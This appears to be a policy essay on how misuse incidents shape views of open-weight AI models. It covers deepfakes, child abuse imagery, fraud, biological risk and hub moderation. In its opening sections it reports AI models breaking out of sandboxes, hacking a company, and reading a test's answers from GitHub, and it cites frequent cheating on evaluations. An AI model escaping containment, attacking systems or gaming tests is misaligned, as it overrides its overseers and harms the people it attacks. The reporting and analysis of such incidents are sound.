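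Opponents of restrictions used the breach to argue their case before anyone knew its cause. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that safeguards had hurt the defence and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a company under attack can't have tools that refuse to examine the evidence, and that open models let his staff work without asking anyone's permission. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both men and notes that Delangue's business is built around open-source AI. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, which stated that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

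OpenAI's announcement should have changed how people saw the danger of open release. The models that did the damage were closed, and they could have attacked in the same way if nobody had published weights. Open release therefore added no marginal risk to the attack, and it probably reduced the harm by speeding up the investigation. People who started following the news on 22 July would have seen the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), but those who stopped on 20 July might remember an unidentified AI hacker that could have been running on a downloaded model.

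The announcement also weakened Sacks's argument, because the attacking models were running with fewer refusals than usual and without the filters that OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI's account does not establish that those safeguards would have stopped the attack, but the incident is a reason for caution about removing them.

Delangue changed his emphasis after the attribution. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said the breach proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a comment from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, pointed out that banning Chinese models would not have prevented an American company's models from escaping an American data centre, and urged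 Britain not to copy such a ban.

OpenAI agreed with Delangue that defenders need capable models, but wanted them to apply for its vetted access programme, and it added Hugging Face. This weakens the claim that only an open-weight model could have handled the investigation, because an investigator who already had vetted access might have been able to use a closed model. Hugging Face would have had to arrange that access before the attack, though, and would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company during an emergency.

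Critics of open release can argue from the same facts that open-weight models could carry out similar breaches once they catch up, with their safeguards removed and no security team watching. The breach showed what a model can do when its refusals are weak and nobody is directing it, and OpenAI warned in August that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. Defenders would have those models too, and a single breach in which GLM 5.2 helped after the fact can't settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

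Some people doubted that the event mattered much. Chatham House mentions a few cynics who accused OpenAI of telling a scare story to show off its technology. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told his staff to remember the "first true AI safety incident". OpenAI said little, which left room for these different interpretations. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach two days after the company's announcement, while executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details.

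### The Kimi K3 test

Two weeks later, an open-weight model made headlines for a similar-sounding incident. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, had been testing Kimi K3 in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep a model away from the outside world. The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed access to GitHub, where programmers store code, so that software could update. Kimi K3 used this access to download the test's files and read the answers. 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, reported these details in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), whose title ends with the question of whether the model was out of control or the test had a loophole.

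Bloomberg added important facts to its story about the test within hours. An early version, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), describes the model escaping from a sandbox belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had not yet replied to questions. In a later version, published in Insurance Journal (2026), the institute said that it took no part in the test, that the sandbox was free software anyone could use, and that the problem came from how Frontier had set it up. Frontier insisted that it had used the default settings. Both versions opened by saying that a Chinese model "broke out" of a testing environment, so someone who read only the first paragraph would have missed the dispute.

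Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 was "a very good hacking model" because it lacked safeguards and anyone could download it. Wang Tiezhen, who used to run Hugging Face's work with Asia-Pacific developers, disagreed. He told the Chinese newspaper that the model had only fetched information from a site it could already reach and had attacked nobody.

Wang's argument is stronger. Taking an answer from an open website is cheating, but it shows little hacking skill, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had already placed the model well below the leading ones. Cheating is also not limited to open-weight models. In July, UK AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Axios put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent.

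Frontier's point about availability has more merit. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that the American models in that summer's other escapes were unreleased or were running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. Kimi K3 was already publicly available, so Moonshot could no longer correct it.

Chinese state media portrayed the report as political. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) describes it as part of an American campaign to scare companies away from Chinese models. Gao and Huang have some evidence that people in Washington liked the idea. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had written in July that agencies could create fear, uncertainty and doubt about Chinese open-source models without banning them. But Gao and Huang offer no evidence that Frontier was part of such a campaign,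 and the institute that publicly disputed Frontier's account belongs to the British government, an American ally.

### What people remember

Public databases can preserve early mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in the UK, though the software was the only British connection in the news reports. It correctly notes that no harm occurred and classes the event as a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an incident.

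Three days later, the monitor combined the test with the other escapes. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot together and describes them as carrying out unauthorised activities, including breaching Hugging Face. The summary omits the fact that Moonshot's model did not break into anything, so someone counting attacks by open-weight models could easily include it by mistake. The OECD warns that these entries do not represent its official views.

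There is much less evidence about what the public remembers. No pollster seems to have asked people whether they know of any of the four incidents, as Pew did for Heartbleed within weeks. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 39 per cent of Americans under 30 had heard of DeepSeek, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 65 and over. People who haven't heard of the company can't think worse of it because its database was exposed, and many of the others may have forgotten the exposure or never known about it.

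### Did attitudes change?

No published survey or media analysis appears to have measured how any of these incidents changed views of open release. The best-timed evidence on AI in general comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center put the same questions to 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and to 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. In the second wave, 39 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Neither figure had changed significantly since the first wave.

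That stability cannot show that the breach had no effect on opinion, because only the last four of the survey's 34 days came after Hugging Face's disclosure, and interviewing ended two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a 12-point rise in opposition to nearby data centres over the same period, so the survey could detect a large change.

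Other surveys have different problems:

- YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 adults between 25 and 27 July, just after the attribution, in a poll that included questions about AI. To reveal a change, those questions would need matching answers from just before the breach, and to bear on open release they would have to mention it.
- In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Well over a year of other news came between the two surveys.
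- Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten now think it does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. But nearly eight in ten also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so hacking may have had little to do with the change.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It tested ways of persuading people to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The first-round script relied on warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face breach came out before the second round, so the researchers added it to a new script. The design cannot separate whether any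 better response to that script came from the breach, the new wording or news that people had seen in the meantime.

In the first round, people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, a frightening incident could make AI seem more dangerous but have little effect on which rules people want.

### What a sound test would need

A pollster would need to ask the same questions shortly before and shortly after an incident. The questions would have to treat open-weight and closed models separately and explain the difference, because general worry about AI could rise while views of open release stayed the same or improved. The pollster should also ask whether people had heard of the incident, and which kind of model they thought was responsible, to distinguish people who blame OpenAI from those who still suspect a downloaded model.

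Measuring how the Hugging Face breach affected opinion would have required three surveys, one before the disclosure on 16 July, one between the disclosure and the attribution on 21 July, and one after the attribution. Few surveys could be arranged within an unexpected five-day gap. A survey that interviews a new random sample every day would cover the gap automatically, but it would still have trouble separating the effect of the breach from that of the Kimi K3 launch, which happened on the day of the disclosure. Questions about something the breach should not affect, such as data centres near people's homes, would help show whether opinion on AI was shifting in general.

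Sample size is a bigger obstacle than it looks. Suppose that 20 per cent of adults hear about a breach, and that among them the share who see AI as harmful rises by 10 points. The national figure then rises by only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. With two samples the size of Annenberg's and a starting figure of 39 per cent, the smallest change that would stand out from chance is about

*1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,330 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,320) ≈ 0.037*

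or 3.7 points, and weighting the answers to match the population usually makes it larger. The survey would probably miss the change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a pollster would need about 9,300 people in each wave. Interviewing the same people twice is more efficient, because their earlier answers predict their later ones. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two, about 2,800 people would be enough.

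A media analysis could show how coverage of the breach changed, even if nobody polled the public in time. Researchers would collect every article on the breach from a fixed list of outlets and have two people independently record whom each article blamed and whether it mentioned open-weight models. Comparing articles from before and after the 21 July attribution would show whether it corrected the first impression. The researchers would have to save each article as it appeared, since outlets may revise their stories, as Bloomberg did when it added the most important facts to its Kimi K3 story after publication. The analysis would not show what readers came to believe.

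An experiment could isolate the effect of attribution on perceived danger. Researchers would give three randomly assigned groups the same account of a breach, but tell one that the model was unknown, another that it was a closed model under test, and the third that it was an open-weight model someone had downloaded. They would then ask everyone how dangerous it is to publish weights. Asking again a month later, after telling the first group that the model was closed, would show whether the correction fully removes that group's suspicion of open weights.

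## How misuse changes the perceived danger

Most misuse of AI models never becomes a news event like the Hugging Face breach. People make fake sexual images or fraudulent messages one at a time, often on their own computers, and the public learns how common this is only if somebody counts the cases. For open-weight models, the evidence varies widely by type of misuse. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of abusive images, but no biological attack involving these models is known to have happened.

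### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted tools for making deepfakes by collecting every model on the hub Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant an open-weight image model adapted to depict a particular real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times in about two years. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released a better open-weight image model, Flux.

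The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Flux and of Stable Diffusion, an older open-weight family. About 2,080 were made to depict real people, and 96 per cent of these versions depicted women.

These tools could not exist in this form without published weights, but the amount of harm they cause is less certain. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, and one download could lead to no deepfakes or thousands. Only 14.5 per cent of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude", but the site discouraged sexual purposes, so uploaders had a reason to hide them.

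In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, from a section of the message board 4chan where users ask strangers to make sexual images of particular people. They found 24,105 abusive items, including 8,203 videos, and used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. The detector attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion and 15.3 per cent to Flux, and 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, a family of models from Alibaba.

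This is the best evidence that people use open-weight models for sexual deepfakes on a large scale, but the percentages are rough. The detector reports only the most likely model, and it could not reliably trace photographs with only the clothing altered. Alibaba also sells access to some Wan models as a hosted service, so some Wan videos may not have come from downloaded weights.

Cui and colleagues also report that 55.8 per cent of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research, and conclude that the abuse has spread to ordinary people. Some of the difference probably comes from where researchers looked, since a leading site in the earlier studies allowed only celebrity targets. Still, given the 4chan figure, it is hard to dismiss deepfakes as a problem only for the famous.

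### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the 2025 videos, 65 per cent were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI.

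The total grew much less than the number of videos. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the total rose 14 per cent in 2025, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025. In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 for that half-year and 4,512 for 2025.

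IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so swings this large may partly reflect changes in either. It also suggests that the wider availability of open-weight video models may have contributed to the rise in 2025.

The IWF calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Its analysts have seen dark-web forums ban members for trying to use hosted models, because the company running the model might identify them. This is direct evidence of what some offenders prefer, but the IWF does not say what share of the 8,029 items came from open-weight models. People on dark-web forums may also be more careful than other offenders.

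American figures are larger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national tip line for child exploitation, received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and NCMEC says these concerned suspected abuse material in AI training data. Amazon said none of the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 involved AI-generated material, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

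Just over 7,000 reports, about 0.5 per cent of the total, concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse imagery. The research institute Childlight uses a figure of more than 400,000, which apparently leaves out Amazon's reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) warns that many of the 400,000 don't establish what part AI played. Many tips come from companies that monitor their own services, so the American figures probably miss much of what offenders do with downloaded models.

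The IWF cites a 2026 British survey in which 60 per cent of young people feared that someone would use AI to make inappropriate images of them. In a March 2026 Savanta poll of 2,204 British adults, 82 per cent wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design, and 78 per cent wanted companies to test for harm before release. The IWF's press release presents the poll as support for a clampdown on "uncensored" tools, but the reported questions are about AI in general and don't mention open weights.

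Governments have mostly targeted the abuse and the tools built for it. The British government proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, and moved to let the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models. South Korea made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes after fake images of pupils, students and soldiers spread through more than 200 schools and other institutions in 2024. None of these measures stops a developer from publishing a general-purpose model.

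### Fraud and cybercrime

The evidence on fraud and hacking consists mostly of individual cases. Bengio and colleagues found many examples of criminals using AI for scams and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage it does. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. Public accounts do not identify the software, so it is unclear whether the fraudsters used an openly released model.

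Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models. In 2023 someone sold WormGPT, a chatbot for fraud and hacking that was reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. Two years later, the security company Cato Networks found newer products with the same name. One ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described an attack on government officials in which the malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, to generate commands. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The malware reached Qwen through a hosted service, which could have blocked its access, but the attackers could also have run the model on their own server.

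A month later the security company ESET reported the first known AI-powered ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used gpt-oss, one of the open-weight models that OpenAI had released that August. The program turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, and it had not been used in any attack.

The best-documented large attack involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could describe the attack and ban the hackers' accounts because they had used its service. If they had downloaded a model instead, its developer would probably never have known.

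Bengio and colleagues say that much of the evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. These companies can see misuse of closed models more easily than misuse of open-weight models, so closed models are likely to be overrepresented. The small number of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

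### The Llama military case

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military use. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. Their June 2024 paper described ChatBIT, a chatbot meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

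The researchers named the model they had used, an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights, which made the link to open release unusually clear. They reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance. Reuters could not confirm that the army had put ChatBIT into service. Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, pointed out that the team had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, a tiny amount for a large model.

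After a news story about the Chinese army's use of Llama's weights, Meta said that its licence prohibited military use and that one outdated model was irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Three days after the story, Meta responded by announcing that American national-security agencies, including the armed forces, and their contractors could use Llama.

The case drew attention because it involved the Chinese army, even though there was no evidence of an injury, a successful attack or a working weapon. By 2026 the army needed American weights less, because most leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies.

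### Feared biological misuse

No publicly known biological attack appears to have involved an open-weight model, so the evidence comes from tests and forecasts. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, which included tuning a copy for harmful tasks. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

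Two accounts of these tests differ. Zhang writes that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI found no "substantially" greater danger than existing models posed. Both can be accurate, because a release can add a little risk without adding much. A good score on written questions does not show that a novice could grow, handle and spread a dangerous microbe.

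Fear of misuse has already changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. These safeguards are less reliable in downloaded models because users can remove them. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release.

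### The Grok scandal as a comparison

If people object to open release itself, misuse of a closed model should alarm them less than similar misuse of an open-weight one. A scandal at the social network X allows a rough test. In December 2025, xAI let Grok, the chatbot built into X, edit pictures. Users could reach this feature only through the company's service, and many asked Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

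The reaction came within weeks. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a Reuters report from 9 January that Grok had limited some image generation after a backlash. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated X, and the European Union backed a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, according to news reports cited in *It Takes a Forum* (2026). The European Commission also opened a formal investigation of X.

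The limits on Grok did not end the abuse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. About 50,000 of them included an image made by Grok that the researchers could examine. They used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to detect sexualised images of real people made without consent, and used human labels to check and adjust the results. They estimated that about 3 per cent of the 50,000 conversations, or some 1,500, contained such images. Four-fifths of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

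Fontana and colleagues argue that building the tool into a social network made the abuse easier. Previously, someone had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, a single public request did all of this. A hosted model with a built-in audience can therefore spread some kinds of abuse faster than a downloaded one.

By these estimates, Grok produced more than ten times as many images in an average day of the scandal as Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in six weeks. The counts are not equivalent, because "sexualised" covers milder pictures than the explicit ones on 4chan, and people who run models at home may never post the results. Even so, the comparison shows that image abuse does not depend on open weights.

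The Grok scandal suggests that the harm and its visibility drove the reaction more than how people accessed the model did. Civitai had hosted tens of thousands of deepfake models for two years without an international response on this scale. But this single comparison can't prove the point, because Grok also had a famous owner, its images appeared in public, and regulators knew which company to contact.

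A smaller case fits this reading. In January 2024, a political consultant used a closed voice service to imitate President Biden in calls discouraging people in New Hampshire from voting. The next month, the US communications regulator declared that the law on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, regardless of the kind of model used.

Whether a model's weights are open matters more for what can be done after misuse, because no company can restrict downloaded copies the way X restricted Grok. Cui and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the explicit models shared through one archive had disappeared from their original hub at least once but could still be downloaded.

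### Frequent harms and feared harms

Image abuse is the best-documented harm from open-weight models, yet arguments for restricting weights seem to focus on hacking, biological weapons and use by foreign militaries.

| Misuse | Best count or study | Link to open-weight models | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 24,105 items in 41 days, from Cui and colleagues | Strong, though hosted tools also produce them | Laws against the images and pressure on platforms |
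| Child abuse imagery | 8,029 items in 2025, from IWF | Fairly strong, based on offenders' stated preferences | Offences for images and purpose-built tools |
| Fraud and cybercrime | Individual cases, with no reliable total | Mixed, with the largest known attack on a closed model | Account bans and limits in company safety policies |
| Military use | One chatbot, described by its makers | Certain, but with no known harm | Concern about China, and wider American military access |
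| Biological attack | Test scores, with no known attack | Hypothetical | Extra safeguards and limits in company safety policies |

Zhang reports that nearly all the safety policies published by leading AI developers set limits for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang's own proposals for open-weight developers cover only those dangers. Özcan and colleagues, who want stricter conditions for releasing the most advanced models, also take their examples from cyberattacks and biology.

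But these sources were always likely to emphasise catastrophes. Companies write such policies for their most capable general-purpose models, while much of the image abuse involves smaller, specialised models from other developers. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues focused on faked sexual images in their 2024 analysis of open release, and found considerable marginal risk. A better test would be to count which harms each speaker used to argue for restrictions in every hearing and official consultation on open weights over several years.

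The claim also treats hacking too much like biological misuse. Criminals and spies already use AI in real attacks, so the harm from hacking is documented, but its connection to open weights is not. For biological misuse, neither the harm nor a connection to open weights has been observed.

Supporters of restrictions have a practical reason to focus on future dangers. Stable Diffusion's weights have been public since 2022, and a ban on new releases would not remove them. Laws against making or sharing abusive images can apply whatever model a person uses. A limit on publishing weights makes more sense for abilities that downloadable models do not yet have.

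This reasoning is weaker for video. Wan, which was released after Stable Diffusion, now appears to produce most of the abusive videos on the 4chan board. New releases can therefore make an existing kind of abuse worse, and the rise in the IWF's count from 13 videos to 3,443 shows how quickly this can happen.

Tens of thousands of documented abusive images have not discredited open weights, although the Centre for Future Generations fears that one serious misuse could. The think tank presumably means a sudden disaster, which would fit the definition of a focusing event, a visible harm that forces a problem onto the public agenda. Image abuse is spread across thousands of victims, many of whom may never discover the pictures, so it rarely produces a single memorable event.

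### Acting before a rare disaster

It can be reasonable to worry more about a harm that has never happened than about one that happens every day. Suppose that restricting the most capable open-weight models would cost a country $2 billion a year in lost benefits, and that an engineered pandemic would cost it $10 trillion. The restriction would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by

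*$2 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0002*

or 0.02 percentage points.

A clean record can't rule out a risk this small. If the chance were the same every year, four years without an attack would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only yearly chances above

*1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53*

or 53 per cent. Excluding a chance of 0.02 per cent would take about 15,000 years without an attack. Capable open-weight models have existed for only a few years, and they keep improving, so even their short record describes weaker models than those now being released.

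Testing can't fully replace the missing record. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, according to Zhang. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Waiting is riskier with open models than with hosted ones, because nobody can recall published weights, while developers can still change a model they host.

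The same arithmetic could justify restricting almost anything with a frightening enough worst case, so the argument needs evidence of how much the restriction would reduce the risk. If would-be attackers could get foreign models that were nearly as good, a national limit might remove only a tenth of the risk. The yearly chance of a pandemic caused with open-weight models would then have to be at least 0.2 per cent for the limit to be worth its cost.

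Precautions before release can also fail. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of its training data, according to Cui and colleagues, but people still adapted the model to make sexual videos. Similar filtering for biology might work better, because laboratory expertise is scarcer than sexual images, but a regulator would need to test that before relying on it.

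## How trust in platforms, developers and countries of origin matters

Almost nobody who downloads a model can tell from its weights how it will behave, so a bank that wants to run DeepSeek's R1 on its own computers has to trust three parties. It must trust the platform hosting the model to supply the file DeepSeek published, without added malware. It must trust DeepSeek to have trained the model competently and described it honestly. And it must trust the Chinese government, whose laws bind DeepSeek, not to have made the company build in something harmful. Regulators depend on the same parties to keep a dangerous model from spreading, but all three lose much of their control once people have copies.

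| Party | What it still controls after release | What it no longer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Its listings, warnings and malware scans, and any models it runs for visitors | Copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere |
| Developer | Its own app and paid service, its documentation, and the next version | How people alter and use the published version |
| Developer's home state | The company's staff, servers and future releases | Copies running on machines abroad |

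### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Anyone can upload a file, so some are malicious. A model file should contain only numbers, but an older format called Pickle can also contain instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file. An attacker can use such instructions to take over the computer of anyone who loads the model.

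Safer formats exist, but many developers still use Pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular collections of files that users had created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026, and found Pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Hugging Face's scanner had given results for 8,859 files, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

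Those 21 files are poor evidence of attacks, because Qin and colleagues counted all of them as harmless in their own tests. The scanning tool that Hugging Face uses raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models, or one in four. People who see that many mistaken warnings may stop reading them and be exposed to a real attack.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. All five were advertised as "uncensored" and came in a format usually considered safer than Pickle. The scan may have missed malicious models that used tricks it wasn't designed to detect, and a download does not prove that anyone ran the file. Still, the detected rate is very low, and people who download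 only from well-known developers' own pages probably face less risk than those looking for models with their safeguards removed.

Hugging Face has acted quickly on some reports. In February 2025 it removed two malicious models within 24 hours, and the scanning tool's makers then improved the tool, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*. In November 2026 it disabled 13 malicious collections on the day they appeared, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Outside security researchers found the problem in both cases. But Malspark's five models were still online when it published its findings.

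### Models that people use to harm others

Moderation is harder when a model works as advertised but harms someone other than the person who downloaded it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face acknowledges that models take more analysis to judge than fixed content like a picture. The policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into computers.

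These rules do not cover models whose safeguards someone has removed without stating a purpose. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site had more than 6,500 such models in July 2026. In October Hugging Face took down one that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up similar models, some by the same person, and did not explain why. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, argues that the result is merely a model that answers questions. Andy Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

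Hugging Face's enforcement has looked inconsistent. In 2023 it removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported. China had blocked the site a few weeks earlier.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European watchdog AI Forensics asked each of the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, which it did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what visitors asked for. Of these requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of the sexual ones (about 61 per cent of all requests) were to undress or sexualise a person.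 These visitors had chosen an unmoderated image editor, so they were not typical Hugging Face users.

The findings drew an official response within two days. In a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan noted that only 3 per cent of nearly 500 Spaces in the audit showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and that nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests involved a minor. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. A month before the audit, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site carried tools for making fake nudes of members of Congress.

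Hassan's letter refers to reports that Hugging Face considers it technically impossible to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform. This is plausible because each Space is a separate program written by its creator. But a week after its audit, AI Forensics published a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. Hugging Face could use a tool like this to find and remove the worst Spaces without reading anyone's requests. It has much less excuse for inaction on Spaces than on downloaded files, because visitors use Spaces through its own site.

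In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would keep carrying models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported growing concern about the site's neutrality. Nvidia has published more than 500 models there and sells the chips that many others run on. It is much richer than Hugging Face and can afford better moderation, but it also profits when people run more models.

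### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai, the hub where Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models, let users offer virtual money for a model or picture they wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. In 43 per cent of them, at least one example picture had an adult rating. The researchers confirmed 323 requests for images of real people, or tools to make them, and some of these were sexually explicit despite Civitai's rules.

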